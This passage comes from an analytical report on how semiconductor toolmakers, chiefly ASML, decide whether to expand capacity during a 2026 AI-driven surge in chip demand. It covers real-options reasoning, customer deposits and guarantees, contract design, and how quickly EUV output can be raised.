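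Waiting is also less attractive if expansion will cost more later. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, studied firms whose costs of expanding change over time or with the amount of capacity they already have. In a surge, toolmakers would compete for the same parts and technicians, which could raise the cost of expanding. If the plant in the example cost 140 after a year instead of 100, waiting would be worth only 10, the same as building now.

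Some evidence suggests that firms behave roughly as the theory implies. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the capacity decisions of Canadian copper mines with the copper prices at which the theory predicts they would invest, and found that the theory explained the timing and size of their investments well. But mining companies can check the public price of copper every day, while a toolmaker has to rely on customers' forecasts, so it may learn less from a year of waiting.

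A toolmaker can also do the slow, cheap parts first. Suppose land, permits and early orders for parts cost 10 of the plant's total of 100, and that completing them this year removes the loss from waiting. The toolmaker pays 10 now, and the other 90 next year only if the surge lasts. This plan is worth 35, compared with 30 for waiting and 10 for building the whole plant now. A toolmaker therefore has a weaker case for refusing the early work than for refusing to build the whole plant.

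ASML's behavior is close to this plan. In July its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the 30% increase planned for 2027 and the further 30% under study for 2028 would fit in its existing buildings. ASML would mainly have to rearrange its cleanrooms and get more from its suppliers, so it would have less to lose if demand faded. When an analyst asked whether ASML was waiting for purchase orders before adding capacity, Dassen said it wasn't. Orders already covered nearly all of its planned low-NA output for 2027. It also had a significant number of orders for 2028, but not yet enough to cover the 110 systems that the second increase would let it build. ASML was acting on forecasts, at least in its preparations.

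A toolmaker's willingness to build also depends on how easily it can cut back later. According to *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, being able to expand later generally weakens a firm's incentive to invest now, while being able to sell off capacity strengthens it. ASML can cancel many of its parts orders and take up leased land in phases, so it should hesitate less than a supplier that has to buy specialised machines outright.

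### Monopoly and rivalry

Waiting is safest for a company whose customers can't buy elsewhere. ASML is in that position in EUV, so it loses relatively little by delivering late. Both calculations then favour caution, because customers will wait for a large share of unfilled orders and delaying a new plant costs less.

A toolmaker with rivals could lose those orders for good. If none of its customers would wait, the newsvendor rule gives a capacity of 125, compared with 108 for a toolmaker whose customers wait half the time and 87 for one whose customers wait 70% of the time. The toolmaker with rivals should therefore build 16% to 44% more for the same expected demand. In the plant example, its loss from waiting might exceed 60, and if so, it should build now.

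The difference is smaller in practice because a chipmaker usually buys each tool from a single supplier and can't switch quickly. A toolmaker may therefore lose few sales to a shortage until the next generation of tools. Managers who look only at this year's cancelled orders will underestimate what the delay cost them.

Evidence that rivalry leads toolmakers to expand earlier is mostly indirect. American machine-tool makers expanded slowly even though they had rivals, and they lost customers to faster Japanese firms. Their case shows that slow expansion can be costly, but not that rivalry prompts earlier expansion.

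Recent sales figures don't show toolmakers with rivals growing faster either. ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, increased its revenue by 44% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, after adjusting for exchange rates (ASM International, *ASM reports third quarter 2026 results*, 2026). ASML's sales rose by 56%, from €7.5 billion a year earlier (ASML, 2025) to €11.7 billion. Prices, upgrades and the mix of machines affect both figures, so they are a poor measure of capacity, but they are some evidence against expecting ASML, the monopolist, to grow the slowest.

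Toolmakers may hesitate partly because chipmakers need all the tools for a fab together. If ASML can supply EUV systems for only a limited number of fabs, makers of etching and deposition tools gain little from building enough capacity to equip more. They might hold some spare capacity to compete with their rivals, but the supply of lithography tools would still limit how much of it they could use for the most advanced chips.

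A monopolist can also gain by limiting capacity even without uncertainty or memory of past crashes, because selling fewer tools may let it charge more for each. In Pindyck's example, the price falls by half a unit for each extra unit sold. With demand known and constant, a monopolist would build 1.5 units of capacity. Many competing firms facing the same demand and costs would together build 3, because none of them would worry about lowering the price for the others.

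ASML has some of this pricing power. Dassen agreed in July that the current market gave ASML "more flexibility for pricing" than at other times, and said the company was using it. Because customers order so far ahead, the effect on revenue would take time to appear. ASML says it prices its tools by their value to the customer, which is higher when chips are scarce.

If chipmakers would pay more however many systems ASML built, a higher price would give ASML a reason to expand. Under the newsvendor rule, raising the margin from 100 to 120 increases capacity from 125 to 129. Pricing power leads to less capacity only if each extra system lowers the price of the rest, so higher prices don't show that ASML is holding back supply to get them. ASML's expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 suggest that it isn't simply trying to keep supply short, though a company with a rival in EUV might still have acted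 sooner.

### Whether the hesitation is sound

Some hesitation is reasonable from the toolmaker's own point of view. Forecasts can be inflated, crashes have cut sales by more than half, and a year's delay costs little if customers wait. Nordqvist adds that trade restrictions could change before ASML delivers the machines. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and new export rules could remove some of that demand even if the AI boom continued.

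Economists also count the value of waiting as a cost. In a later paper on antitrust, Pindyck argues that the option to wait, which a firm gives up by investing, is as relevant a cost as the direct cost of a machine or factory. So a toolmaker that declines to spend 100 on a plant worth 110 is not necessarily being timid or abusing its market power.

One objection is that ASML can afford to take more risk. It bought back about €1.1 billion of its own shares in the second quarter of 2026. By the earlier estimate, the buildings and machinery for a 30% expansion would cost about €2.0 billion, so two quarters of buybacks at that rate would pay for them. A company that was short of money, or that feared a crash might ruin it, would keep its cash instead.

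The buyback used most of ASML's free cash flow (the money left after running and investing in the business), which was €1.3 billion for the quarter. ASML also paid a dividend, and its cash reserves shrank. It could slow its buybacks if it needed to. In October 2025, ASML said it wouldn't complete its previous €12 billion buyback programme by the end of that year, as it had originally planned to do.

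The buyback therefore shows that ASML can pay for more capacity, but not that it should build more. In the plant example, the toolmaker does better by waiting, however rich it is. Buybacks are also weak evidence of monopoly, since ASM International, which has rivals, authorised a €300 million buyback during its own record year. Output may be limited by suppliers rather than money. ASML can't use €1.1 billion to get more optics next quarter if Zeiss lacks the machines and trained staff to make them.

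A stronger criticism is that toolmakers ignore what their caution costs everyone else. The newsvendor rule includes only the toolmaker's margin. Suppose a chipmaker would earn another 300 from each tool, after paying for it. The yearly cost of capacity is then only 5% of the two companies' combined gain, so the best capacity is 149 instead of 125. Going from 125 to 149 would cost the toolmaker about 210 a year on average and give chipmakers about 820. If the toolmaker had built only 87 because its customers would wait, it would be much further from the best capacity, since chipmakers lose output during the wait even if the toolmaker eventually gets its sale.

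The figure of 300 is illustrative, but the gap between the toolmaker's losses and its customers' is real. By the industry estimates cited earlier, one day's delay in installing capacity could cost a chipmaker more than the price of an average tool. Society loses less than the sum of chipmakers' losses, because a chipmaker without a tool may lose sales to one that has it. The loss to society also depends on how the missing chips would have been used, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome the delay.

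Building too much capacity can also do harm. If toolmakers expanded for a surge in demand that then faded, they would lay off workers, and suppliers that had borrowed to expand might fail. That would leave the industry with less capacity for the next surge. The case for building more is therefore stronger for cheap, reversible steps than for large specialised plants.

Hesitating looks sound for toolmakers with patient customers but too costly for the industry as a whole, at least while chipmakers earn so much from each extra tool. In the example, chipmakers could pay the toolmaker 400 a year to build capacity for 149 tools, and both sides would be better off. They may still fail to agree, because each chipmaker would rather the others paid for capacity that serves them all, and a toolmaker can't be sure which customers will still want their tools when the capacity is ready.

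## Judging which orders and guarantees would change the decision

Toolmakers would build more if customers took on some of the risk that demand falls. Customers can do this with commitments ranging from a firm order to a promise to pay for machines even if they never collect them. A toolmaker can compare these commitments by asking how much the customer would lose if it didn't buy, and how much of that money the toolmaker would receive.

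### Ranking the signals

The table runs roughly from the weakest signal to the strongest.

| Signal | What the customer loses if it doesn't buy | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Nothing except some trust | Very little | Date, quantity, solvency and later demand |
| Shared investment | Little, since it keeps its shares | Lack of money for development | Date, quantity and later demand |
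| Chipmaker's long-term contracts with its own customers | Chip sales, and perhaps penalties | Doubt about demand for chips | Date and number of tools |
| Fab under construction | The use of the building | Doubt that the tools will have a home | Date, quantity and later demand |
| Firm order without a deposit | Whatever the toolmaker can claim under the contract | Date and quantity, if the customer keeps to them | Renegotiation, solvency and later demand |
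| Paid option on capacity | The option fee | Part of the cost of holding capacity | Whether the customer will use it |
| Cancellation fee | The fee | Part of the loss from cancellation | Solvency, postponement and later demand |
| Down payment | The deposit, if the toolmaker may keep it | The same loss, with the money already in hand | Losses above the deposit, postponement and later demand |
| Promise to pay whether or not it takes the tools | The full agreed payment | Quantity, while the contract lasts | Solvency and later demand |
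| State purchase guarantee | Nothing, because the state pays | Quantity and chipmakers' solvency | A change of policy, and demand after the guarantee ends |

The ranking can change with the amounts, since a large option fee protects a toolmaker better than a small deposit. The amounts matter more than what the contract is called. Suppose a chipmaker pays 5 now for the right to buy a tool and another 25 if it takes the tool. Ordering the tool for 30 with a cancellation fee of 5 would cost it the same, whether or not it took the tool. Cachon (2003) notes this equivalence in *Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts*, a review of research on contracts between suppliers and buyers. In practice, an option fee or a deposit is safer for the toolmaker because it already has the money, while it would have to collect a cancellation fee from a customer that may be short of cash.

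A fab under construction is credible evidence that a chipmaker plans to buy tools, because building one is expensive, but the chipmaker can still stop. In July 2025 Intel halted projects in Germany and Poland and slowed construction in Ohio to bring its capacity into line with customers' commitments, according to MarketBeat's *Intel Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Tools usually cost more than the building, so a chipmaker that stops before buying them can still save most of the money.

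Long-term contracts with cloud companies make chip demand more certain, but they don't determine how many new tools a chipmaker needs. The chipmaker may be able to meet part of its obligations by upgrading its machines or by moving some over from making less profitable chips.

A toolmaker can also make the customer's forecast partly binding. *Supplier Commitment and Production Decisions Under a Forecast-Commitment Contract* analyses contracts in which the customer's minimum order depends on its forecast. If a chipmaker must buy at least 70% of what it forecasts and is sure it needs ten tools, it can forecast 14 without risk, but a forecast of 20 would oblige it to buy 14. The minimum therefore limits risk-free exaggeration to about 40%.

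Unlike with most guarantees, the chipmaker risks nothing under a state guarantee, so it is not evidence of what chipmakers will buy. But a government is much less likely than a chipmaker to run out of money in a chip slump. A government would probably do better to pay for idle capacity than to buy finished machines that no fab wants.

### How large a guarantee has to be

In the earlier example, a plant costs 100 and will be worth 180 if a surge in demand lasts or 40 if it fades. At even odds, building now gains 10 on average and waiting a year gains 30, even though waiting costs 20 in missed sales if the surge lasts.

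Suppose customers promise to pay the toolmaker 40 if it builds now and demand fades. Its loss in that case drops from 60 to 20, and it gains 30 on average by building now, the same as by waiting. Any promised payment above 40 makes building now the better choice.

If the surge has only a 30% chance of lasting, building now without a guarantee loses 18 on average, while waiting gains 18. For building to match waiting, the guarantee must be worth 36 on average. Customers would pay only if the surge fades, which happens 70% of the time, so the payment must be about 51.

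Write *p* for the chance that the surge lasts, *L* for the toolmaker's loss if it builds and the surge fades, and *d* for what it loses by waiting if the surge lasts. The payment that makes building now as good as waiting is

*G* = *L* − *d p* / (1 − *p*)

The table applies this to the example, where *L* is 60 and *d* is 20. The third column assumes that customers and the toolmaker agree about the odds. The last column shows how much customers would have to gain from getting tools early, if the surge lasts, for the guarantee to be worth its cost to them.

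| Chance that the surge lasts | Payment needed if it fades | Average cost to customers | Gain from early tools that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 30% | 51 | 36 | 120 |
| 10% | 58 | 52 | 520 |

Once the odds that the surge will last are worse than even, the payment customers must promise rises more slowly than the chance of having to make it. It never needs to exceed 60, the toolmaker's whole loss. But customers benefit from early tools only if the surge lasts, so when the chance of that is 10%, a guarantee makes sense only for customers who would gain a great deal. The payment is smaller when delay costs the toolmaker more. If waiting cost the toolmaker 40 instead of 20, customers would have to promise only 20 at even odds.

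If a customer is more confident than the toolmaker that a boom will last, it can expect to pay less by promising money in a slump than by giving a subsidy at the start. If the toolmaker puts the chance that the boom lasts at 30% and the customer puts it at 90%, a promise of 51 would persuade the toolmaker as well as a subsidy of 36. The customer expects the promise to cost it about 5, but it would spend the 36 even if the boom lasted.

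Customers can also guarantee too much. With a guarantee of more than 60, the toolmaker would gain by building even if it were sure the surge would fade. If it has to bear some of the loss, it has a reason to refuse when it sees a warning sign its customers have missed.

### Why a costly promise makes a forecast believable

A commitment can also show the toolmaker how confident its customer is. Cachon and Lariviere (2001), in *Contracting to Assure Supply*, modelled a buyer that knows whether demand for its product is likely to be high or low, and a supplier that doesn't. The supplier is the only source of an essential part. The buyer gives a forecast and offers a contract, the supplier builds capacity, and the buyer places its final order after learning more about demand.

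The supplier in this model ignores a high forecast that comes without a commitment. As Cachon explains, a buyer always wants more capacity when it isn't paying for it, so a buyer with poor prospects would give the same high forecast. The supplier does believe a low forecast, because a buyer with good prospects has no reason to give one. To convince the supplier, a buyer with good prospects has to offer terms that a buyer with poor prospects wouldn't copy.

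Suppose extra capacity is worth 60 to a confident chipmaker and 40 to a doubtful one. The confident chipmaker could show its confidence by paying a flat fee of 41, which the doubtful one wouldn't match, but the fee would use up most of the 60. It could instead promise to pay 67 if it turns out not to need the capacity. If the chance of that is 10%, the promise costs it only about 7 on average. If the doubtful chipmaker's chance is 60%, it would gain nothing by making the same promise, because the average cost would be about 40.

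Offering a higher price per unit can work too. A buyer with high demand already wants to pay a fairly high price, because the supplier builds more capacity when it earns more on each unit. A small increase from the price that suits that buyer best costs it almost nothing, but would hurt a buyer with low demand.

A firm commitment may lead the supplier to make units that nobody needs. If both sides already knew the buyer's prospects, they would do better without the commitment. Toolmakers and chipmakers can avoid some of this waste if the customer promises to pay for idle capacity but doesn't have to take unwanted machines.

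*Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information* (Özer and Wei, 2006) compares two contracts that let a buyer credibly share its forecast with a supplier. In a capacity reservation contract, the buyer pays a fee that depends on how much capacity it reserves, and the supplier sets the fees so that the buyer's choice reveals its forecast. For example, a toolmaker might charge 5 to reserve five tools and 25 to reserve ten. A chipmaker will pay the extra 20 only if reserving the second five is worth at least that much to it. In an advance purchase contract, the buyer places a firm order before the supplier secures its capacity, and the size of the order reveals the buyer's forecast.

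Neither contract necessarily leads to the capacity that is best for the two companies together. Özer and Wei show that an advance purchase can lead to that capacity if it is combined with a suitable payback agreement, under which the buyer compensates the supplier for unused capacity. The better contract depends partly on the profit margin and on how much more the buyer knows than the supplier.

A chipmaker's commitment gives a toolmaker such as ASML only limited information about future demand. The chipmaker knows more than ASML about its own fabs and contracts, but perhaps not much more about whether AI spending will last. Its deposit protects ASML from part of the loss if spending falls, but is weaker as evidence that spending won't fall.

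### Paying for capacity instead of tools

Customers can also pay directly for the capacity they want. In the earlier calculation, a unit of capacity cost the toolmaker 20 a year and each tool earned it a margin of 100, so it built capacity for 125 tools. If we also count the 300 that a chipmaker earned from each tool, the best capacity for the two companies together was 149 tools.

Suppose chipmakers pay the toolmaker 15 a year for each unit of capacity above 125. This lowers the toolmaker's own cost for each of those units to 5, so it keeps building until the chance of a shortage falls to 5%, which again happens at 149 units. Chipmakers pay about 360 a year for the extra 24 units and gain about 820 from the additional tools. The payment turns the toolmaker's loss of about 210 a year on those units into a gain of about 150.

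This works only if the payment depends on the toolmaker building the capacity. If the toolmaker receives the 360 either way, each extra unit still costs it 20, so it does best to keep the money and stop at 125. Cachon and Lariviere call this voluntary compliance. The buyer often can't verify capacity, because it depends on staffing, schedules and the share of parts that pass inspection.

Even if a supplier must refund its reservation fee for any unit it fails to deliver, it may still take the fee without building the capacity. Cachon points out that when demand is low, the buyer never asks for the missing units, so the supplier keeps the fee. Chipmakers would therefore do better to pay in stages as the toolmaker finishes cleanrooms, hires assemblers and secures parts. Cachon also describes a proposal to penalize the supplier for each reserved unit it doesn't deliver, and the penalty can be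 large enough to make the supplier build.

Intel has paid toolmakers for options of this kind. Peng, Erhun and colleagues (2012), in *Capacity Planning in the Semiconductor Industry*, two of whom worked at Intel, describe a system that gave the company two ways to buy a machine. The "base" mode was cheaper but slower, and the "flexible" mode was faster but cost more. Intel made its decisions in three stages:

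- It first negotiated a combination of price and lead time for each mode.
- It then reserved a total number of machines in each mode before the planning period began. Peng's dissertation, *Dual-channel sourcing and selling strategies in operations management* (2011), describes a reservation fee paid to the supplier at this point.
- As newer demand forecasts came in, it decided how many machines to order in each mode.

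Suppose the chipmaker is certain to need ten tools and has a 40% chance of needing five more. A tool costs 30 with slow delivery. With fast delivery it costs 33, plus 2 paid upfront for the option to order it. Ordering all 15 with slow delivery would cost 450. Ordering ten that way and buying options on the other five costs 310, plus 165 if the chipmaker uses them, or 376 on average. The options save it an average of 74, assuming it couldn't resell tools it didn't need.

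Whether options are better for the toolmaker depends on what the customer would have ordered without them. A firm order for ten tools with options on five more brings in less than a firm order for 15, but more than a firm order for ten alone. The toolmaker also has to keep capacity ready for five tools it will probably not sell, so the option fee has to cover enough of that cost.

Peng and colleagues report that the system saved Intel tens of millions of dollars on one process technology, or generation of chipmaking methods. *Optimizing Capital Investment Decisions at Intel Corporation*, Intel's own account, reports hundreds of millions of dollars in savings and at least $2 billion in revenue upside from a wider programme that also changed how the company ordered, shipped and installed tools. Intel was spending over $5 billion a year on manufacturing equipment. *2012 Edelman Finalist Intel*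 (2012), published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, links the programme's results to Intel's move to a new manufacturing process during an economic crisis. Intel used the system again for later moves.

These estimates come from people who built or used the system, and they measure Intel's gains. They are good evidence that a large chipmaker will pay for faster delivery, but not that toolmakers added factory space in return. A toolmaker might have met Intel's earlier dates by stocking parts or delaying other customers' orders.

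ASML's 2012 customer investment programme paid for development but guaranteed little about later purchases. Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of ASML for €3.85 billion, but ASML planned to return all of that cash to its other shareholders, so it couldn't spend it on factories. The customers also promised €1.38 billion over five years for research to speed up work on EUV and on tools for larger, 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry never adopted. ASML (2012) said the results would be available to every chipmaker. Owning shares didn't oblige the customers to buy tools, but Intel also committed to advance orders for development and production tools, on agreed conditions, and planned to record part of its research money as prepayment for future tools, according to Power Systems Design's *Intel invests in ASML EUV lithography*. Those orders gave ASML some assurance of sales.

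Chipmakers that didn't join the programme could also benefit from its research. The benefits of capacity payments are easier to restrict, because a toolmaker can serve the customers that paid first, before it serves the others. That gives each chipmaker a reason to contribute instead of leaving the cost to its rivals.

### What customers committed in 2026

In April, ASML (2026) said its customers' investments were "supported by long-term agreements with their own customers". In July, Fouquet said these agreements let chipmakers see unusually far ahead in their markets, which encouraged them to make long-term commitments of their own (ASML, 2026). He also said that ASML's existing orders for 2028 had prompted it to study a further expansion for that year, which is some direct evidence that firm orders affect its decisions.

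According to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*, customers began committing to orders with down payments in the second quarter, which gave ASML the confidence to expand. ASML already held large advance payments at the end of 2025, so the change may have been in the size of the payments or in how far ahead customers were willing to pay.

It is hard to tell how much the deposits affected ASML's expansion plans. Between April and July, ASML raised its planned output of low-NA EUV systems for 2027 from at least 80 to about 85 and began studying a larger increase for 2028. But chipmakers also raised their own investment plans in those months, so ASML might have done the same without the deposits.

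TradingView's *Key facts*, an automated summary of Reuters reporting from October, states that ASML now requires large deposits to discourage cancellations, and that it has paused new orders for 2029 and 2030 while it reassesses capacity and whether customers will be ready for the tools. If this is accurate, ASML wants customers to pay for a place in the queue and is checking that they will have somewhere to put the machines.

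ASML's accounts give a rough upper limit on the size of earlier deposits. At the end of 2025, its net contract liabilities were €18.9 billion, about 49% of its €38.8 billion backlog. These liabilities included advance payments for services as well as machines, so the average deposit on a tool was probably below 49%. The cash ASML receives in a single quarter is a poor guide to deposit size because it depends on when customers make their down payments. ASML largely attributed its cash outflow in early 2026, when orders were very strong, to that timing.

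### How guarantees fail

A deposit may be too small to affect the decision to build. Suppose demand fades and customers cancel eight tools priced at 30 each. A 10% deposit leaves the toolmaker with 24. If it has already spent 3 per tool on parts it can't reuse, that uses up all 24 and leaves nothing to cover the plant. To have 40 left, the amount needed at even odds, it would need deposits of about 27%.

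Deposits also give little protection against delay. Suppose a chipmaker pays a deposit of 25% of a tool's price, then postpones delivery by two years. If it could have earned 5% a year on the deposit, the delay costs it about 2.5% of the price, while the toolmaker may have a production hall sitting idle for those two years. Chipmakers often change delivery dates, so a contract needs a charge for postponement as well as cancellation.

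Customers may also try to renegotiate in a slump, when the guarantee matters most, as ASML found in 2001. A toolmaker can insist on payment, but doing so could alienate one of the few companies that might buy its next machine. Cachon notes that the chipmaker in the research on forecasts was powerful enough to refuse finished equipment until it was needed. ASML has more leverage in EUV, where it has no rival.

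If the toolmaker expects to collect only 60% of what customers promise, a guarantee of 40 is worth 24. At even odds, building now would be worthwhile only if customers promised 67, which is more than the toolmaker's entire loss of 60. Unwritten promises are weaker, because a customer will keep one only while the relationship is worth more than the money it would save by breaking it, so a very generous unwritten promise can be less convincing than a modest one.

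Guarantees from several customers may all depend on the same demand. Suppose four chipmakers each promise to pay 10 if demand fades, and each has a 20% chance of being unable to pay when it does. If their failures to pay were unrelated, the toolmaker would receive nothing in about one slump in 625. If all four sold to the same cloud companies and failed together, it would receive nothing in one slump in five. The average payment is 32 in both cases, but a toolmaker or supplier that has borrowed to build may not survive a slump in which nobody pays.

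A cash deposit that the toolmaker already holds avoids this problem, up to its amount. A guarantee from a company with large profits outside AI, such as a large cloud company, would also help. If the cloud company gave the guarantee directly to the toolmaker, chipmakers and chip designers could not discount its forecast before it reached the toolmaker. An AI developer whose income depends on the boom would be a weaker guarantor.

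A boom can also end after the contracts run out. Morningstar modelled a bad case in which ASML finishes its expansion in 2028 and sales growth then stalls for two years while chipmakers absorb the new capacity. Earnings per share in 2029 would be €57 instead of €77, a drop of 26%. Deposits on tools for 2027 and 2028 wouldn't cover that shortfall, because customers would already have taken delivery of those tools. The new plant would by then have earned back part of its cost, so a late slump does less harm than an early one. Morningstar's case is also mild compared with the crash of 2008 and 2009.

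A guarantee to the toolmaker may also leave its suppliers exposed. Suppose the toolmaker's plant needs an optics supplier to spend 20 on a plant of its own. The supplier's plant would be worth 26 if the surge lasts and 4 if it fades. If the odds are even and waiting a year would cost the supplier only 1 in missed sales, it needs a guarantee of 15 to build now. That is three-quarters of its plant's cost, compared with 40% for the toolmaker, because the supplier has less to gain from a lasting surge.

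Customers would then have to promise 55 in total, with 15 going to the supplier. If they promise 40 and the toolmaker keeps it all, the supplier is still better off waiting. The toolmaker may then build a hall it can't use because it lacks optics, leaving its customers short of tools even if they were right about demand.

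## Estimating the delay between rising demand and more tools

Guarantees can persuade a toolmaker to expand, but chipmakers still have to wait for the tools. The toolmaker has to notice that demand is rising, decide to expand, raise its output, and install the extra machines in its customers' fabs. A guarantee can greatly shorten the first two steps, but it does much less to speed up the last two.

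ASML's delay is the easiest to measure, because the company reports every quarter and in 2026 gave the number of machines it planned to make. But quarterly reporting also limits the precision, since ASML may have known something for nearly three months before it told investors.

### How ASML's plans changed

In July 2025 ASML said it couldn't confirm that its sales would grow in 2026. By October, according to ASML (2025), a "flow of positive news", much of it about AI investment, had reduced some of its doubts, but it expected demand from Chinese customers to fall significantly. It told investors only that it didn't expect 2026 sales to fall below 2025's. Executives said AI investment took time to turn into orders and would show up only partly in 2026, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

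Three months later ASML reported record orders. It then raised its plans for low-NA EUV systems several times, as the table shows. The April figures come from ASML (2026) and MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the July figures from ASML (2026) and Morningstar, and the October figures from *ASML Holding NV* (2026).

| Date | What ASML expected | Low-NA EUV in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 |
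|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Growth in 2026 unconfirmed | – | – | – |
| October 2025 | 2026 sales no lower than 2025 | – | – | – |
| January 2026 | Sales of €34–39 billion in 2026 | – | – | – |
| April 2026 | Continued growth | At least 60 | At least 80 | – |
| July 2026 | Supply that matches demand | About 65 | About 85 | 110 under study |
| October 2026 | Supply that falls short in 2027 and 2028 | About 65 | About 85 | Looking for more than 110 |

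ASML took about six months to notice the surge in demand, measured from its doubts in July 2025 to its record orders in January 2026, or three months if measured to its better news in October. Both figures may be too low, because ASML's customers had to notice first. A cloud company that raised its plans in the spring of 2025 would have had to persuade a chip designer and then a chipmaker before the change reached ASML.

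The decision to expand is harder to date, because ASML made it in steps. It gave a first figure for 2027 about three months after reporting record orders, and a higher one three months after that. Even then the plan wasn't final. According to Statementdog, Fouquet said in July that demand for 2027 had not settled, and demand for 2028 certainly hadn't.

An analyst on the same call asked whether 85 and 110 systems would meet demand. Fouquet said yes, but warned that demand was still changing. By October, the answer had changed to no. Customers then expected their own chip supply to fall short until at least 2028, and some wanted to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030. KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reports that JPMorgan analysts also left a meeting with ASML's chief financial officer expecting the company to look for ways to make more than 110.

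The October figures are ASML's latest. It next reports results on 27 January 2027 and plans to update its longer-term outlook at an investor day on 10 June.

### How a low forecast held back immersion systems

In 2025, ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion systems, which shows how a cautious forecast turns into a shortage. The forecast seems to have been low partly because ASML expected Chinese customers to buy a smaller share of these machines.

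Demand rose instead. By January 2026, ASML expected limited immersion supply to be one of the factors holding down its gross margin that year, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In April it said the year had started slowly, but it hoped to sell nearly as many immersion systems as in 2025. In July it expected to match the 2025 total, with about 130 systems, by catching up in the second half.

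It therefore took ASML and Zeiss at least six months to return to a production rate they had already achieved, even though they had the design, the buildings and the trained staff. A toolmaker that wants to exceed its previous rate should expect to need longer.

The recovery also came too late to produce any growth. ASML will ship about as many immersion systems in 2026 as in 2025, even though its customers were raising their investment plans and its EUV output was growing fast. Customers who didn't get their machines early in the year lost some months of production, even if ASML delivers all of them by December.

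Keeping Zeiss producing at its 2025 rate would have protected ASML against a shortage of optics at little cost. If demand had fallen as expected, ASML could have used the surplus optics later, because it was still selling large numbers of the machine they fit. Zeiss would have carried some of the risk, so ASML might have had to promise to buy the optics. That promise would have helped far more in mid-2025 than in January 2026, when ASML was already short of optics.

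### Raising output in the same buildings

Because the second Eindhoven campus will help only after 2028, ASML has to get more machines out of the cleanrooms it already has.

ASML builds and tests each EUV system in a cleanroom space it calls a cabin. A few quarters before July 2026, a machine spent about 22 weeks there before shipping. ASML wants to cut that to 15 or 16 weeks, partly by testing less, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Dassen said ASML could do this while maintaining quality, and that customers were open to it.

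The effect on output follows from a simple rule. If each cabin holds one machine at a time and never stands empty, then

machines per year = number of cabins × 52 / weeks per machine

At 22 weeks per machine, building 65 machines a year would take up about 28 cabins. The same cabins could build 89 machines a year at 16 weeks each, or 95 at 15 weeks. Either would be enough for the 85 machines planned for 2027, but not for 110, which would take 32 to 34 cabins.

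ASML also has prototypes and research machines in some of its cabins, and is looking for somewhere else to put them so that every cabin can produce machines for customers. By this estimate it needs to free four to six cabins to reach 110, which sounds feasible, though ASML hasn't said how many it has.

The estimate is a little optimistic, because ASML had probably already shortened the cycle somewhat when it was building its 65 machines for 2026. If those machines took an average of 20 weeks each, ASML needed only 25 cabins to build them. At 15.5 weeks per machine, it could build about 84 a year in the same cabins and would have to free eight more to reach 110.

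A shorter cabin cycle raises total output more than it shortens any one customer's wait. TNW reports that delivery takes more than a year from the order, so well over half of the wait comes before the machine reaches a cabin. Saving six or seven weeks in the cabin would shorten a 60-week wait by only about a tenth but raise yearly output by around 40%.

Less testing might also move some of the delay into the customer's fab. If a machine leaves Veldhoven with a fault that the old tests would have caught, engineers have to find it during installation. A planner should therefore measure the delay up to when a tool starts producing wafers rather than when it ships.

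These measures only help if suppliers keep up. ASML and its suppliers had already invested heavily in the parts of the supply chain that take longest to expand, which Dassen called the long lead time items. He said they were now working to get the most out of those investments. Some of the investments probably date from the 2022 plan, which aimed at 90 low-NA systems a year, so suppliers may already be prepared for most of what 85 machines would require. Building 110 would exceed that plan.

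Zeiss can't use its high-NA equipment to make up a shortage of low-NA optics, because the two kinds need completely different production tools. Fouquet said that high-NA systems would become an option for adding capacity as they matured, but ASML expected to deliver only four or five in 2026. Samsung plans to use them in high-volume production from 2028 and TSMC from around 2030, so they can't do much to ease a shortage in 2027.

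### How long the increase takes

When an analyst asked how long new capacity takes to have an effect, Dassen said the 30% planned for 2027 was a good guide. ASML speeds up production quarter by quarter, so it ends each year building faster than it began.

When output is growing, a yearly total is lower than the rate of production at the end of that year. Suppose output grows steadily by 30% a year and ASML makes 65 machines in 2026. It would finish 2026 building at a rate of about 72 a year, make 85 in 2027, and finish 2027 at a rate of about 93. Someone comparing 2027 shipments with a claim about year-end capacity could mistake the eight-machine difference for a missed target.

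ASML's growth in 2026 was faster than 30%. Fouquet put the increase in low-NA EUV shipments at more than 50%, to a total of 65, which implies that ASML shipped only a little over 40 in 2025. But suppliers had prepared for more machines than customers wanted in 2025, so part of the jump came from using existing capacity. ASML (2026) also credits a lot of work on output for the total. The first increase after a quiet period should come sooner than the next one, because suppliers still have spare capacity to use.

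ASML's response to the shortage of October 2026 gives some idea of when that slack runs out. In July, Dassen had said that ASML would see what else it could do if customers needed more than 85 systems in 2027. Three months later they did need more, but ASML offered no higher figure for 2027, and Fouquet said that it was looking for extra capacity "especially in 2028 and beyond". It seems that by October ASML could add little to the next year's output, even with orders in hand.

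Assembling tools faster doesn't help a customer that has no cleanroom space for them. An analyst from the bank Berenberg told ASML in July that chipmakers were short of cleanroom space in 2026 and would have more in 2027 and 2028. If a toolmaker had delivered all its extra machines in 2026, some would have sat uninstalled. Memory makers are planning several very large fabs that will open in phases over the coming years.

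### What 30% more tools adds to chip production

Dassen said that the 30% increase in EUV systems for 2027 would mean about 45% more added wafer capacity than from the machines shipped in 2026, because the new machines will be faster. In 2026 ASML is still shipping some of the older D model along with the E model, but it expects to use up the D model's optics around the end of the year. In 2027 it will ship mostly E models and a few of the new F model.

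A made-up mix of machines shows how the figures fit together. The D model processes about 160 wafers an hour, the latest version of the E model 230, and the F model 260.

| Year | Machines shipped | Wafers an hour added |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 D and 45 E | 13,550 |
| 2027 | 80 E and 5 F | 19,700 |
| Increase | 31% | 45% |

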